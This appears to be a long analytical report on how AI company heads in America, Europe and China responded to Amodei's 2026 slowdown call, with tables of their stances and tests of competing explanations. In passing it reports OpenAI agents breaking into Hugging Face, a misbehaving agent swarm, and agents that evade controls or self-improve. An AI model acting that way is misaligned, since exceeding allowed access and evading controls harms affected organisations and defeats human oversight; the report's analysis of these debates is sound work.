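In the second step, frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let leading developers work together on safety measures. He argued that companies should set voluntary standards while governments wrote laws, since laws take time.

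In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, and would have to find ways to verify that everyone complied. But in the same essay, Amodei wrote that it would be gravely dangerous for America and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. He also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

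In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wanted America to maintain export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. He called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

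### American replies

Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) lists Hassabis and Nadella among those who also agreed. Parekh described Hassabis as still running Google DeepMind, but ChinaTalk had reported his resignation from Google in August, so Hassabis may have been speaking only for himself.

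Nadella's agreement is the more surprising, because in 2023 he was "not at all worried" about AGI, so his label, "rejects", may be out of date. But a chief executive can support a slowdown for many reasons, including worry about cyberattacks on his customers, and Parekh's one-line summary does not include Nadella's.

On 28 September, OpenAI went beyond agreeing with the essay and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, Constantin reported. It had also promised to disclose unexpected or unauthorised behavior by its models regularly. Anthropic, meanwhile, had not slowed its own work, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Global Times cited. This does not break Amodei's word, since he had asked for a joint slowdown, but embedded evaluators do not by themselves slow a lab down.

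The American government was unsympathetic at first. On 13 September President Trump played down the calls to intervene, saying America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, co-chair of his council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. Huang also opposed a slowdown, arguing that safety and speed do not conflict.

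The US government then adopted some of Amodei's safeguards without accepting his case for going slower. Trump had planned to discuss AI governance with Xi Jinping on 24 September. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also said that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

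Some American critics objected mainly to the antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Their objection is about who should set the rules, so someone who fully shares Amodei's fears could also make it. His November proposal for legislation partly addressed this objection.

### European replies

Almost all European companies were hostile to the call. Mistral said in a statement that some incumbents were using the moment "to consolidate their market position" and that the risks had been clear for months.

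Mensch expanded on the charge in a CNBC interview on 29 September, calling the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies such systems to its customers. He had no plans to slow down, and thought the American lead was "not extremely large".

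Mensch's charge of negligence differs from his argument in February, when he called extreme risks science fiction. By accusing his rivals of failing to guard against a real hazard, he accepted that the incidents mattered. He did not say that such agents could cause a catastrophe, and his label is still "rejects". LeCun also blamed bad engineering for the break-ins, and by October both Frenchmen held that uncontrolled agents are a practical problem that competent companies can solve.

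Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that it was time "to accelerate", although he might have had more reason than anyone to want a slowdown, since OpenAI's agents had broken into his company. He did endorse one part of Amodei's essay, the proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. Both positions suit his business, because Hugging Face depends on a steady supply of open-weight models and the evaluators would work inside other companies.

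The other corporate replies came from executives who do not head their companies. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German developer Black Forest Labs, said that holding new entrants back with "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of Proton, a Swiss company that mainly makes privacy software, called the American position "totally self-serving" and thought the labs wanted to keep Europe dependent on them.

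Daniel Abbou, who leads Germany's AI industry association, told Reuters that the debate was "irrelevant" for European firms because they first had to catch up. His remark was about priorities, and a firm that is behind may see catastrophic risk as someone else's problem without denying that it exists.

Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected more generally that regulation is no longer genuine if a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and escape competition law. Amodei wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab, but in September the labs were still going to choose the evaluators themselves.

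### Chinese replies

The Chinese government answered before any Chinese company head did. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said at a press conference that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

Four days later Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted several analysts who thought the slowdown call served American commercial interests. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders wanted to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that large companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, but smaller ones would struggle. Mistral and Black Forest Labs made much the same argument that week. Global Times itself accepted that AI raised legitimate safety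 concerns and that the world needed to discuss them.

Xu Zhijun, also known as Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, responded to the American calls to slow down on 17 September, when a journalist asked him about them at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Huawei builds its own AI models and is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train them.

Xu began by saying that most Chinese models are open, so outsiders can see how far they have come, according to ITHome's account of the transcript Huawei published in October. American labs have much more computing power, he said, so perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) reports that he said "maybe" those labs can perceive a kind of risk that Chinese developers cannot.

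Xu concluded that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could feel the risks too, and that they might then see things as the leading American labs do. He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. His repeated "maybe" shows that he was offering a possible explanation, not predicting that Chinese founders would start warning about the risks.

Xu's answer counts as "acknowledges". When asked, he granted that the Americans might be perceiving a real danger, and unlike Mensch, he did not accuse them of bad faith. But he did not say what the danger was, and he may have been thinking of cyberattacks rather than mass death.

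His premise has some independent support. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said in a Wall Street Journal article that Stan cited that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. Amodei's two reasons, recursive self-improvement and a misbehaving swarm, fit this explanation well because both appear first in the most capable systems. But the Associated Press noted that Chinese models are just as capable as American ones by some measures. METR had also published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so a Chinese founder could read about the swarm without having built one.

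Xu's advice to speed up is more reasonable than it sounds, because it resembles Amodei's reasoning about 2023. Both think a developer learns little about dangerous behavior from a model too weak to show it. But a lab that speeds up until it can see the danger will have little time to deal with it. If the danger is recursive self-improvement, the systems may by then be improving too fast for anyone to study them carefully.

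Huawei also has a commercial reason to want Chinese labs to speed up, because they would need more of its equipment. Xu said the same day that the company could not make enough to meet domestic demand.

Huang told an American conference that nobody in China talks about AI doom, according to ITHome. His claim is wrong about Chinese scientists, several of whom have discussed loss of control for years, and incomplete about the government. Reuters described Chinese officials as treating advanced AI as powerful but manageable. They were drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents and developing safeguards against agents that evade controls or attack outside systems. Amodei described the same hazards in his account of the Hugging Face incident, but Beijing wants to manage them without slowing down.

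Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told an AI governance forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, also quotes him as saying that China should not restrict development "simply because of one concern or another". He added that regulation should aim to make AI systems trustworthy. Gao is a scientist and adviser, not a company head, so his speech is evidence about official thinking but not about the views of company leaders.

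### Heads with no recorded reply

English-language news from September contains no known reply by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Zhang Peng of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) or Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, although Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked Chinese labs to help pace frontier AI development on the day Xu spoke. Any of the three may have replied in a Chinese-language interview or post that foreign reporters did not pick up.

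Zhang's answer would be the most useful, because eleven months earlier he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a much bigger request than a slowdown. Liang is less likely to have replied, because DeepSeek was reportedly ordered not to speak to the media without approval.

In Japan, Masayoshi Son replied in October, telling a podcast host that he did not favour slowing down. Replies by South Korean and Indian company heads have not been checked, so no conclusion can be drawn about their views.

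The table lists the company heads whose replies are on record. It separates their views on a slowdown from their views on the danger, because the two often differ.

| Head | Company | On slowing down | On the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | xAI | Agreed | Warned of it |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Agreed; cancelled a release | Warned of it |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind, until August 2026 | Agreed | Warned of it in July |
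| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Agreed | No recent statement known |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Opposed | Put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero |
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | Opposed | Agents do unexpected things; blamed negligence |
| Clément Delangue | Hugging Face | Opposed, but wanted evaluators | No statement known |
| Xu Zhijun | Huawei | Wanted Chinese labs to speed up | American labs may perceive real risks |
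| Masayoshi Son | SoftBank | Opposed | "Super dangerous" in the wrong hands |

The four who agreed all led American-owned companies, or had until a few weeks earlier. Of the five who did not agree, only Huang dismissed the danger outright, while Xu and Son accepted that it might be serious. The table leaves out heads of small firms, including Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who has long campaigned for stricter limits than Amodei's.

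### The request to keep chips from China

Replies to Amodei's essay are a poor measure of how AI leaders differ on risk, because the essay combined a claim about danger with a request to harm the Chinese industry. A Chinese founder had good reason to object to the request whatever he thought of the claim. At the leaked DeepSeek meeting, investors had worried most often about whether the company could train its models on Chinese chips. Even if Liang was as frightened as Amodei, he could hardly have endorsed an essay that asked Washington to keep advanced chips from him.

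The request also makes the official reply ambiguous. Global Times reported that Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. "Fearmongering" may therefore have meant frightening Americans about China rather than everyone about AI. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, complained to Global Times that Amodei's demands used the language of safety to preserve American dominance. Liang was objecting to the demands on grounds of chips and power, and said almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

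Xu's reply suffers less from this problem. In the reported answer, he did not mention the chip controls, which both help and hurt Huawei. Reuters attributes the company's outsize share of China's $50 billion market for AI chips to the American controls that shut out Nvidia's best products, so they help Huawei sell chips. But restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which Amodei also wanted to keep, make it harder for Huawei to manufacture them. These mixed interests may partly explain why Xu could discuss the American warnings calmly, though he may also just be a calmer speaker than the foreign ministry.

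Mistral, a French company, accused the American labs of self-interest in much the same words as the Chinese analysts, although Amodei had not asked Washington to keep chips from France or Germany. So Chinese critics would probably have objected to the slowdown call even without the chip request, though perhaps less angrily.

Zhang Peng signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which did not ask anyone to withhold chips, while Liang and Eddie Wu did not sign it. The chip request may explain Zhang's apparent lack of a reply in September 2026, but it cannot be the only reason Liang and Wu have been quiet about catastrophic risk.

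### The advantage to whoever leads

A slowdown can also favour the companies that are ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to go public. Global Times, citing Reuters, put the planned share sale at $100 billion and the company's valuation at around $2 trillion, and noted that Amodei published his essay the day after the plans became known.

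Whether a slowdown protects the leading labs depends on who has to slow down. If only the most advanced labs held back, everyone else could catch up, and Mensch should have welcomed the idea. If the rules also bound companies approaching the frontier, the current ranking would tend to stay the same. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, assumed the second version when he accused the leaders of making "everyone behind them slow down". Amodei proposed limits for frontier labs in democratic countries and wanted to bring China under similar ones. Mistral was outside that group in September, but Mensch expected its next model to close much of the gap, so the limits could soon have applied to Mistral too.

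Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right, Beijing could believe everything Amodei wrote and still refuse Amodei's terms, so an official's refusal is weak evidence of what that official thinks about the risk.

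Altman and Musk agreed with the call, but this is weaker evidence that they believe in the danger because both run companies that could benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. Anthropic also pays Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Global Times. Their older warnings are better evidence because they had less to protect when they made them.

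Amodei has partly conceded the point about leaders. In his November essay he wrote that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices more forcefully, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He said Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Few of those who replied in those weeks gave up much by doing so. Mensch admitted that agents misbehave, but Mistral sells monitoring for them. Delangue welcomed evaluators who would be watching companies other than his own. The clearest exception is OpenAI, which cancelled a product it had been about to launch.

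## Which explanation fits all the cases

Twenty-one company heads have a label so far. The table groups them by label and adds four features that might explain the labels. "Yes" under political constraint means that the person works under a government that has punished outspoken founders, but does not mean that anyone ordered them to avoid this subject.

| Head | Label | Closeness to the frontier | Political constraint | Ties to AI safety circles | Open-weight or catch-up business |
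|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Warns | At it | No | Yes, by 2013 | No |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Warns | At it | No | Yes, by 2015 | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind until August 2026 | Warns | At it | No | Yes, from 2010 | No |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Warns | A little behind | No | Yes, by 2014 | Catching up |
| Connor Leahy, Conjecture | Warns | Far behind | No | Yes | No |
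| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI until 2024 | Warns | Far behind in language models | No | Unclear | Open-weight |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Acknowledges | Owns a leading lab | No | None known | No |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | Acknowledges | Owns part of OpenAI | No | None known | No |
| Zhang Peng, Z.ai | Acknowledges | Behind | Yes | Some, through Chinese scientists | Both |
| Xu Zhijun, Huawei | Acknowledges | Behind | Yes | None known | Catching up |
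| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Rejects, but softening | Somewhat behind | No | None known | Both |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Rejects (2023) | Owns part of OpenAI | No | None known | No |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Rejects | Supplies the leading labs | No | None known | No |
| Andrew Feldman, Cerebras | Rejects | Supplies OpenAI | No | None known | Catching up in chips |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Rejects | Behind | No | None known, though he worked at DeepMind | Both |
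| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Rejects | Uses a different technology | No | None; a long-standing critic | New challenger |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Silent | Behind | Yes, with a reported media order | None known | Both |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Silent | Behind | Yes | None known | Both |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Silent | Owns part of Anthropic | No | None known | No |
| Mukesh Ambani, Reliance | Silent at one summit | Far behind | Some; needs the government's goodwill | None known | Catching up |
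| Nandan Nilekani, Infosys | Silent at one summit | Far behind | Little | None known | No |

### Political constraint

If fear of the state keeps Chinese executives quiet, as Wang argues, they should be quieter than people in the same business elsewhere, and they are slightly quieter. Two of the four labelled Chinese heads are silent, compared with three of the 17 others, and two of those three are counted as silent only because they said nothing about catastrophe at one summit.

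Eleven of the 17 company heads outside China don't warn of catastrophic risk either, though they are free to speak, so the lack of warnings from Chinese heads needs no special explanation. It is odder that no Chinese head has rejected the danger. Six of the 17 have, and Liang and Wu have much the same commercial reason to do so as Mensch, who runs Mistral.

Political constraint could explain this too, because ridiculing the danger may be as unwise in China as warning about it. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a press report in which Xi Jinping warned that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". He may have meant unemployment or threats to the party's power, which the report had just discussed, rather than AI systems that disobey people. Even so, a Chinese founder who dismissed loss of control as science fiction would risk seeming to contradict him.

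The same press report describes the closest thing to censorship of AI safety complaints. Censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media compared people worried about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. These complaints were about ordinary product failures and job losses, but a founder could reasonably conclude that pessimism about AI is unwelcome.

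The constraint explanation fits Zhang Peng worst, because his record includes more than his two signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) also lists a 2024 speech in which he stressed the need for research on aligning superintelligent systems with human aims. At the Seoul summit that year, he called it "imperative" to develop robust safety measures as his company moved towards AGI. Zhang, Liang and Wu all work under the same government, so constraint alone can't explain why they differ.

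### Distance from the frontier

Xu Zhijun thinks Chinese developers may be too far behind to feel the danger. If so, the heads of the most capable labs would warn of catastrophic risk, and the heads of trailing labs would begin to worry only as they caught up.

Closeness to the frontier can't explain every leader's fears. It fits Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, but Musk, Altman and Amodei were all worried by 2015, when no lab had anything resembling general intelligence, and Leahy and Mostaque gave their warnings while at companies far behind the frontier.

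Access to the best models does not reliably produce worry either. The Future of Life Institute cites the podcaster Lex Fridman's 2025 interviews with Hassabis and Pichai, who could both see Google's unreleased models. Hassabis said it was unclear "how controllable" superintelligence would be. Pichai spoke enthusiastically about recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most fears, saying he thought it would dramatically speed up creation.

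Meta fits this explanation poorly because it had the money and the researchers to know what was happening at the frontier, yet Zuckerberg dismissed the danger for years. A defender could answer that Meta was never quite close enough to the frontier. That may be true, but the only reason to draw the line just ahead of Meta is that Zuckerberg did not warn.

Nvidia is even harder to explain. Huang sells chips to most of the leading labs and has to plan his products around what they expect to build, so he is among the best-informed people in the industry. A fair objection is that a chipmaker sees orders, not how models behave, and that a misbehaving swarm of agents alarmed Amodei. But this objection doesn't apply to Nadella, whose company was using OpenAI's models in its own products in 2023 when he said he was not at all worried.

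Distance from the frontier does better at explaining when leaders warn. Amodei and Altman both sounded more alarmed in 2026, after AI had begun to help build its successors, and Nadella came to support a slowdown the same year. Mensch may soon provide a test, since he says Mistral is only a few months behind. If its models reach the frontier and he still calls catastrophic risk science fiction, it will be hard to maintain that being near the frontier makes people warn.

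### Founding history

All five AI leaders with clear ties to the people who first worried about superintelligence warn of catastrophic risk. Of the 16 others, only Mostaque does. No other column in the table matches who warns as closely.

The match between leaders' ties and their warnings is partly circular, because a person who fears superintelligence is likely to seek out others who do. Leahy founded Conjecture to work on AI safety, so his tie and his warning are almost the same fact. The test is fairer when the evidence of a leader's worry predates the company. Amodei's 2013 debate, Musk's 2014 remark and Altman's February 2015 blog post meet this condition. The early evidence for Hassabis is weaker because it comes mainly from his co-founder Shane Legg.

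Contact with worried people is not enough to make an AI leader worry about catastrophic risk. Mensch worked for Hassabis's company, and LeCun shared a Turing Award with two of the best-known scientists who warn of extinction.

Meta's case also gives some support. The Future of Life Institute found that the company put more emphasis on catastrophic risk after a leadership change in 2025 put Alexandr Wang in charge of its work on superintelligence. Before he joined, Wang had written a paper with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security and could let rogue actors make bioweapons. Zuckerberg still runs Meta, so its documents changed while its owner and home country stayed the same. But legal deadlines in Europe and America were approaching, and several companies expanded their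 safety frameworks at about that time, so legal compliance may explain part of the change at Meta.

Founding history also explains differences within China. Zhang is the only labelled Chinese head with known links to scientists who fear catastrophe. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhang's company, signed a 2024 statement about "catastrophic risks that could arrive at any time". Liang, Wu and Xu have no such links on record, and Xu acknowledged the danger only when a journalist asked.

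If this is right, American leaders stand out because the early discussion of superintelligence took place mostly in English, among people who lived near San Francisco or London and could raise money there. Nationality would then matter much less than who a founder was arguing with around 2012. The weakness of this explanation is that the five people knew each other's work, and several knew each other, so they are closer to one case than to five independent ones.

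### Commercial interest

One problem with the accusation that warnings are a form of advertising, which Amodei denies, is that frightening people can lose a company money as well as make it. Axios observed that portraying AI as dangerous helps with fundraising, because it implies that only a few firms can build it safely, but makes "a scary pitch to consumers". Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. If warning and reassurance can both be good for business, business interest is compatible with whichever an executive chooses.

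A narrower version is easier to test. Rules on powerful models would hurt companies that are behind, especially those that publish their weights, so we would expect their heads not to encourage such rules by warning about the danger. Six heads in the table have run companies best known for open-weight models. Others, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, have published some weights but are not known mainly for open models. Of the six, Zuckerberg and Mensch reject the danger, Liang and Wu are silent, and Zhang acknowledges it. Only Mostaque warned, and he did so while his company's main product was a model anyone could download.

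Commercial interest fits five of the six cases, but this is weak evidence because company heads usually don't warn of catastrophic risk anyway. It better explains which of the leaders who don't warn will attack the warnings. Those who sell chips and models to everyone else, such as Huang, have good reason to do so, and several do. By the same reasoning, the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba should attack the warnings too. They don't, so another cause, such as political constraint or a habit of avoiding foreign quarrels, may also be involved.

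Individual records point both ways, since LeCun's opinion is older than his company but Altman's optimism peaked with OpenAI's growth.

### The mood of the home public

Executives might also be responding to public opinion. If so, we would expect warnings from executives in countries where people are worried about AI, but not in countries where people are optimistic about it.

The usual evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and matched the samples to each adult population by age, gender and region, according to Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries*. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that the survey ran between November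 2024 and January 2025, so the answers predate all the warnings of 2026.

They named a particular use of AI and asked how its benefits compared with its risks "for you personally". The percentages below include everyone who said the benefits outweighed the risks, whether slightly, plainly or strongly.

| Country | Benefits outweigh risks | Labelled heads based there or counted there |
|---|---|---|
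| China | 69% | Two silent, two acknowledge |
| India | 55% | Two silent at one summit |
| South Korea | 49% | None labelled |
| Japan | 41% | One acknowledges |
| Germany | 37% | None labelled |
| Britain | 37% | Two warn |
| United States | 35% | Four warn, one acknowledges, four reject, one silent |
| France | 33% | Two reject |

The samples averaged about 1,000 people per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points either way. The gap between China and America is far too large to be chance, but the gap between America and France could be. The French are therefore about as doubtful as the Americans, yet the two French AI leaders are among the most dismissive of the danger anywhere. Within America, four AI leaders warn of the danger and four reject it, though they all live among the same public.

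The question also has little to do with catastrophe. Someone can think a medical chatbot does more good than harm and still fear superintelligence. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) asked respondents about 13 kinds of harm, from hacking and job loss to environmental damage, but not about extinction or loss of control. Countries differed much less on those 13 harms, with concern ranging from 67 per cent in China to 87 per cent in Greece. In a separate sheet of the Chinese results, only 10 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while 63 per cent thought AI needed regulation. People in China are evidently optimistic about AI but don't think it is harmless.

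Wang warns against taking even the optimism at face value, because censors shape what people in China read about AI and there are no independent groups to organise discontented people. This is a good reason to question how people came to be optimistic, but a weaker reason to think they lied to pollsters.

A smaller survey is more relevant because it covered the kind of people who go on to work at DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reported that students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, which might have made them careful, but one of the two researchers said online that none of the students they dealt with had seemed worried about filling in the survey.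 The result is some evidence that Chinese founders grew up in a setting where fear of rogue AI was uncommon.

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* draws on the polling firm's 2026 survey of 32 countries. It compares how nervous and how excited people feel about AI, which is a different question from whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Of the Americans asked about AI's present effect on society, 35 per cent called it negative, 10 per cent called it positive, and most of the rest saw a mixture. But Canadians, Australians and the British were also more nervous and less excited than most, so the mood is not unique to the United States, where most of the people warning about catastrophic risk live.

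### Whether leaders shape public fear or follow it

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained in March 2026 that company heads were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece in the Australian business publication Capital Brief, made the same case. It said that founders who had compared their product to nuclear war now seemed baffled that people believed them.

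Messages do have some effect. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, those who read a frightening account of AI's existential risk rated that risk higher than those who did not. The pattern Ipsos found also roughly fits the idea that American warnings spread most easily to other English-speaking countries.

Other evidence suggests that executives are not the main cause. In the 17 countries the Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50 to 41 per cent in two years. It fell from 72 to 55 in India and from 71 to 44 in Brazil, although no well-known company head in either country was predicting disaster. People had started using ChatGPT and similar tools in the meantime, and the researchers think experiencing the tools' faults made people more wary. American warnings also reached India and Brazil, so executives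 may still have contributed to the decline.

Fear of extinction also seems to move people less than more immediate worries do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Ipsos attributes Americans' gloom about AI mainly to a general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful", though it adds that many Americans do see AI as a risk to humanity.

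The idea that leaders follow the public fits the cases less well. Musk, Altman and Amodei spoke of superhuman machines when few people had any opinion about them. By 2026 the public had turned hostile, and Axios found chief executives looking for a more uplifting message, which gave them a reason to warn less. Yet six months later Amodei and Altman were warning more. Public mood may still matter to leaders who have no strong view. A Chinese executive who talked of extinction would probably confuse customers sooner than he would annoy officials.

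The Pew Research Center found more concern than excitement about AI across 25 countries, using nationally representative surveys of 28,333 adults outside America. Axios therefore overstated the case when it called the fear of AI "largely a U.S. phenomenon". America differs in how many of its company heads encourage the fear.

### What silence is worth as evidence

People who cite political constraint usually note that Chinese AI leaders don't warn about catastrophic risk and infer that they are afraid to. How strongly the lack of warnings supports that inference depends on how often people who are not afraid also don't warn.

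To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of executives under political constraint are silent, 5 per cent reject the danger and 5 per cent warn of it. Among free executives, suppose that 30 per cent are silent, 60 per cent reject the danger and 10 per cent warn of it. If there are 100 executives of each kind, the chance that a given executive is constrained is 50 per cent before we know what they have said.

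| What the executive does | Of 100 constrained | Of 100 free | Chance that the executive is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is silent | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Rejects the danger | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| Warns | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Does not warn (silent or rejects) | 95 | 90 | 51% |

Of the 185 executives who do not warn, 95 (51 per cent) are constrained. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether an executive is constrained from the fact that they do not warn, because nearly all constrained and unconstrained executives behave that way. Silence is more informative, since 90 of the 120 silent executives (75 per cent) are constrained, and this information is lost if silence and rejection are counted together.

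The result changes if the free executives are all heads of frontier labs. Suppose that only 40 per cent of them fail to warn. Then 95 of the 135 executives who do not warn are constrained, or 70 per cent. The Chinese founder's failure to warn is now fairly strong evidence of constraint, only because the comparison group has changed. Obsolete described the warnings of the top American labs as "something unusual", and someone who treats those labs as the norm will almost automatically conclude that Chinese founders who do not warn are afraid to.

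Executives who are constrained in what they can say may not be hiding a warning. Suppose they hold the same opinions as free executives, and that those who warn or reject the danger under constraint would do the same if they were free. In the first example, 10 of the 100 constrained executives would warn if they were free, and five of them already do. The 90 who stay silent would include five suppressed warners, 55 suppressed sceptics and 30 people with nothing to say, so about 6 per cent of them would be hiding a warning. With frontier heads as the comparison, 60 would warn if they were free, so 55 of the 90 silent executives, or 61 per cent, would be hiding a warning.

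For Liang the first step hardly matters, because Reuters has reported an order restricting his company's contact with the media. It is unclear whether he is hiding a warning, and that depends on whether he resembles Amodei or Mensch. His company's position is closer to Mensch's, and the leaked minutes, which contain no mention of danger, also suggest that he is more like Mensch.

Wu's silence and Liang's should not count as two independent observations. Both men trail the American labs and work under the same government, so whatever keeps one quiet may well keep the other quiet too. Counting the silences as independent would raise the 75 per cent to 90. The illustration also doesn't account for Zhang and Xu, who acknowledged the danger without quite warning of it.

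### Weaknesses in the comparison

None of the four Chinese heads warns, but four people are too few to support a theory of Chinese politics. Outside China, six of 17 labelled heads warn. If Chinese heads warned at the same rate, and independently of each other, a group of four would still include no warner about 18 per cent of the time. At the hypothetical rate of 10 per cent for free executives, it would include none about 66 per cent of the time.

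The 17 are not a fair sample of company heads either. Only three are silent on catastrophic risk, because articles about it seldom mention executives who say nothing on the subject. Most silent executives probably run firms that no table includes. Adding them all would sharply reduce the share who warn and make the American warners look more exceptional.

Reporters also favour alarming stories. Headlines turned Chen Deli's remarks about jobs into a warning to humanity, and described Son as "warning" of a future he was looking forward to. Given this bias, if a Chinese founder had said in Mandarin that AI might kill everyone, some English-language outlet would very probably have reported it. The apparent lack of Chinese warners is therefore likely to be real, at least among the famous companies.

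Dull remarks are much less likely to reach foreign readers. If a Chinese chief executive told a trade magazine that talk of extinction was nonsense, English readers might never hear of it, whereas Mensch says such things in interviews that Le Monde translates. The absence of Chinese leaders who mock the risk is the best evidence for constraint in the whole comparison, but it could partly reflect which remarks reach English readers.

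Translation adds smaller errors. In Le Monde's English headline, Mensch called the warnings "distraction tactics", but in the interview text he called them "largely diversions, very deliberately crafted", a more direct accusation. Son's harshest words to the South Korean president come from an adviser's summary. One translated phrase is not enough to justify a label, and Son's label would be different if a few words from Kyoto had gone unreported.

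A search in Chinese would help more than further argument. A researcher could search interviews with Yang Zhilin, Yan Junjie and Robin Li for the Chinese terms that Wasil and Durgin used for officials and scholars, and collect dismissals as carefully as warnings. If one of the three had warned, the Chinese rate would rise from none in four to one in seven, or 14 per cent, between the 10 per cent in the illustration and the 35 per cent among the heads labelled elsewhere.
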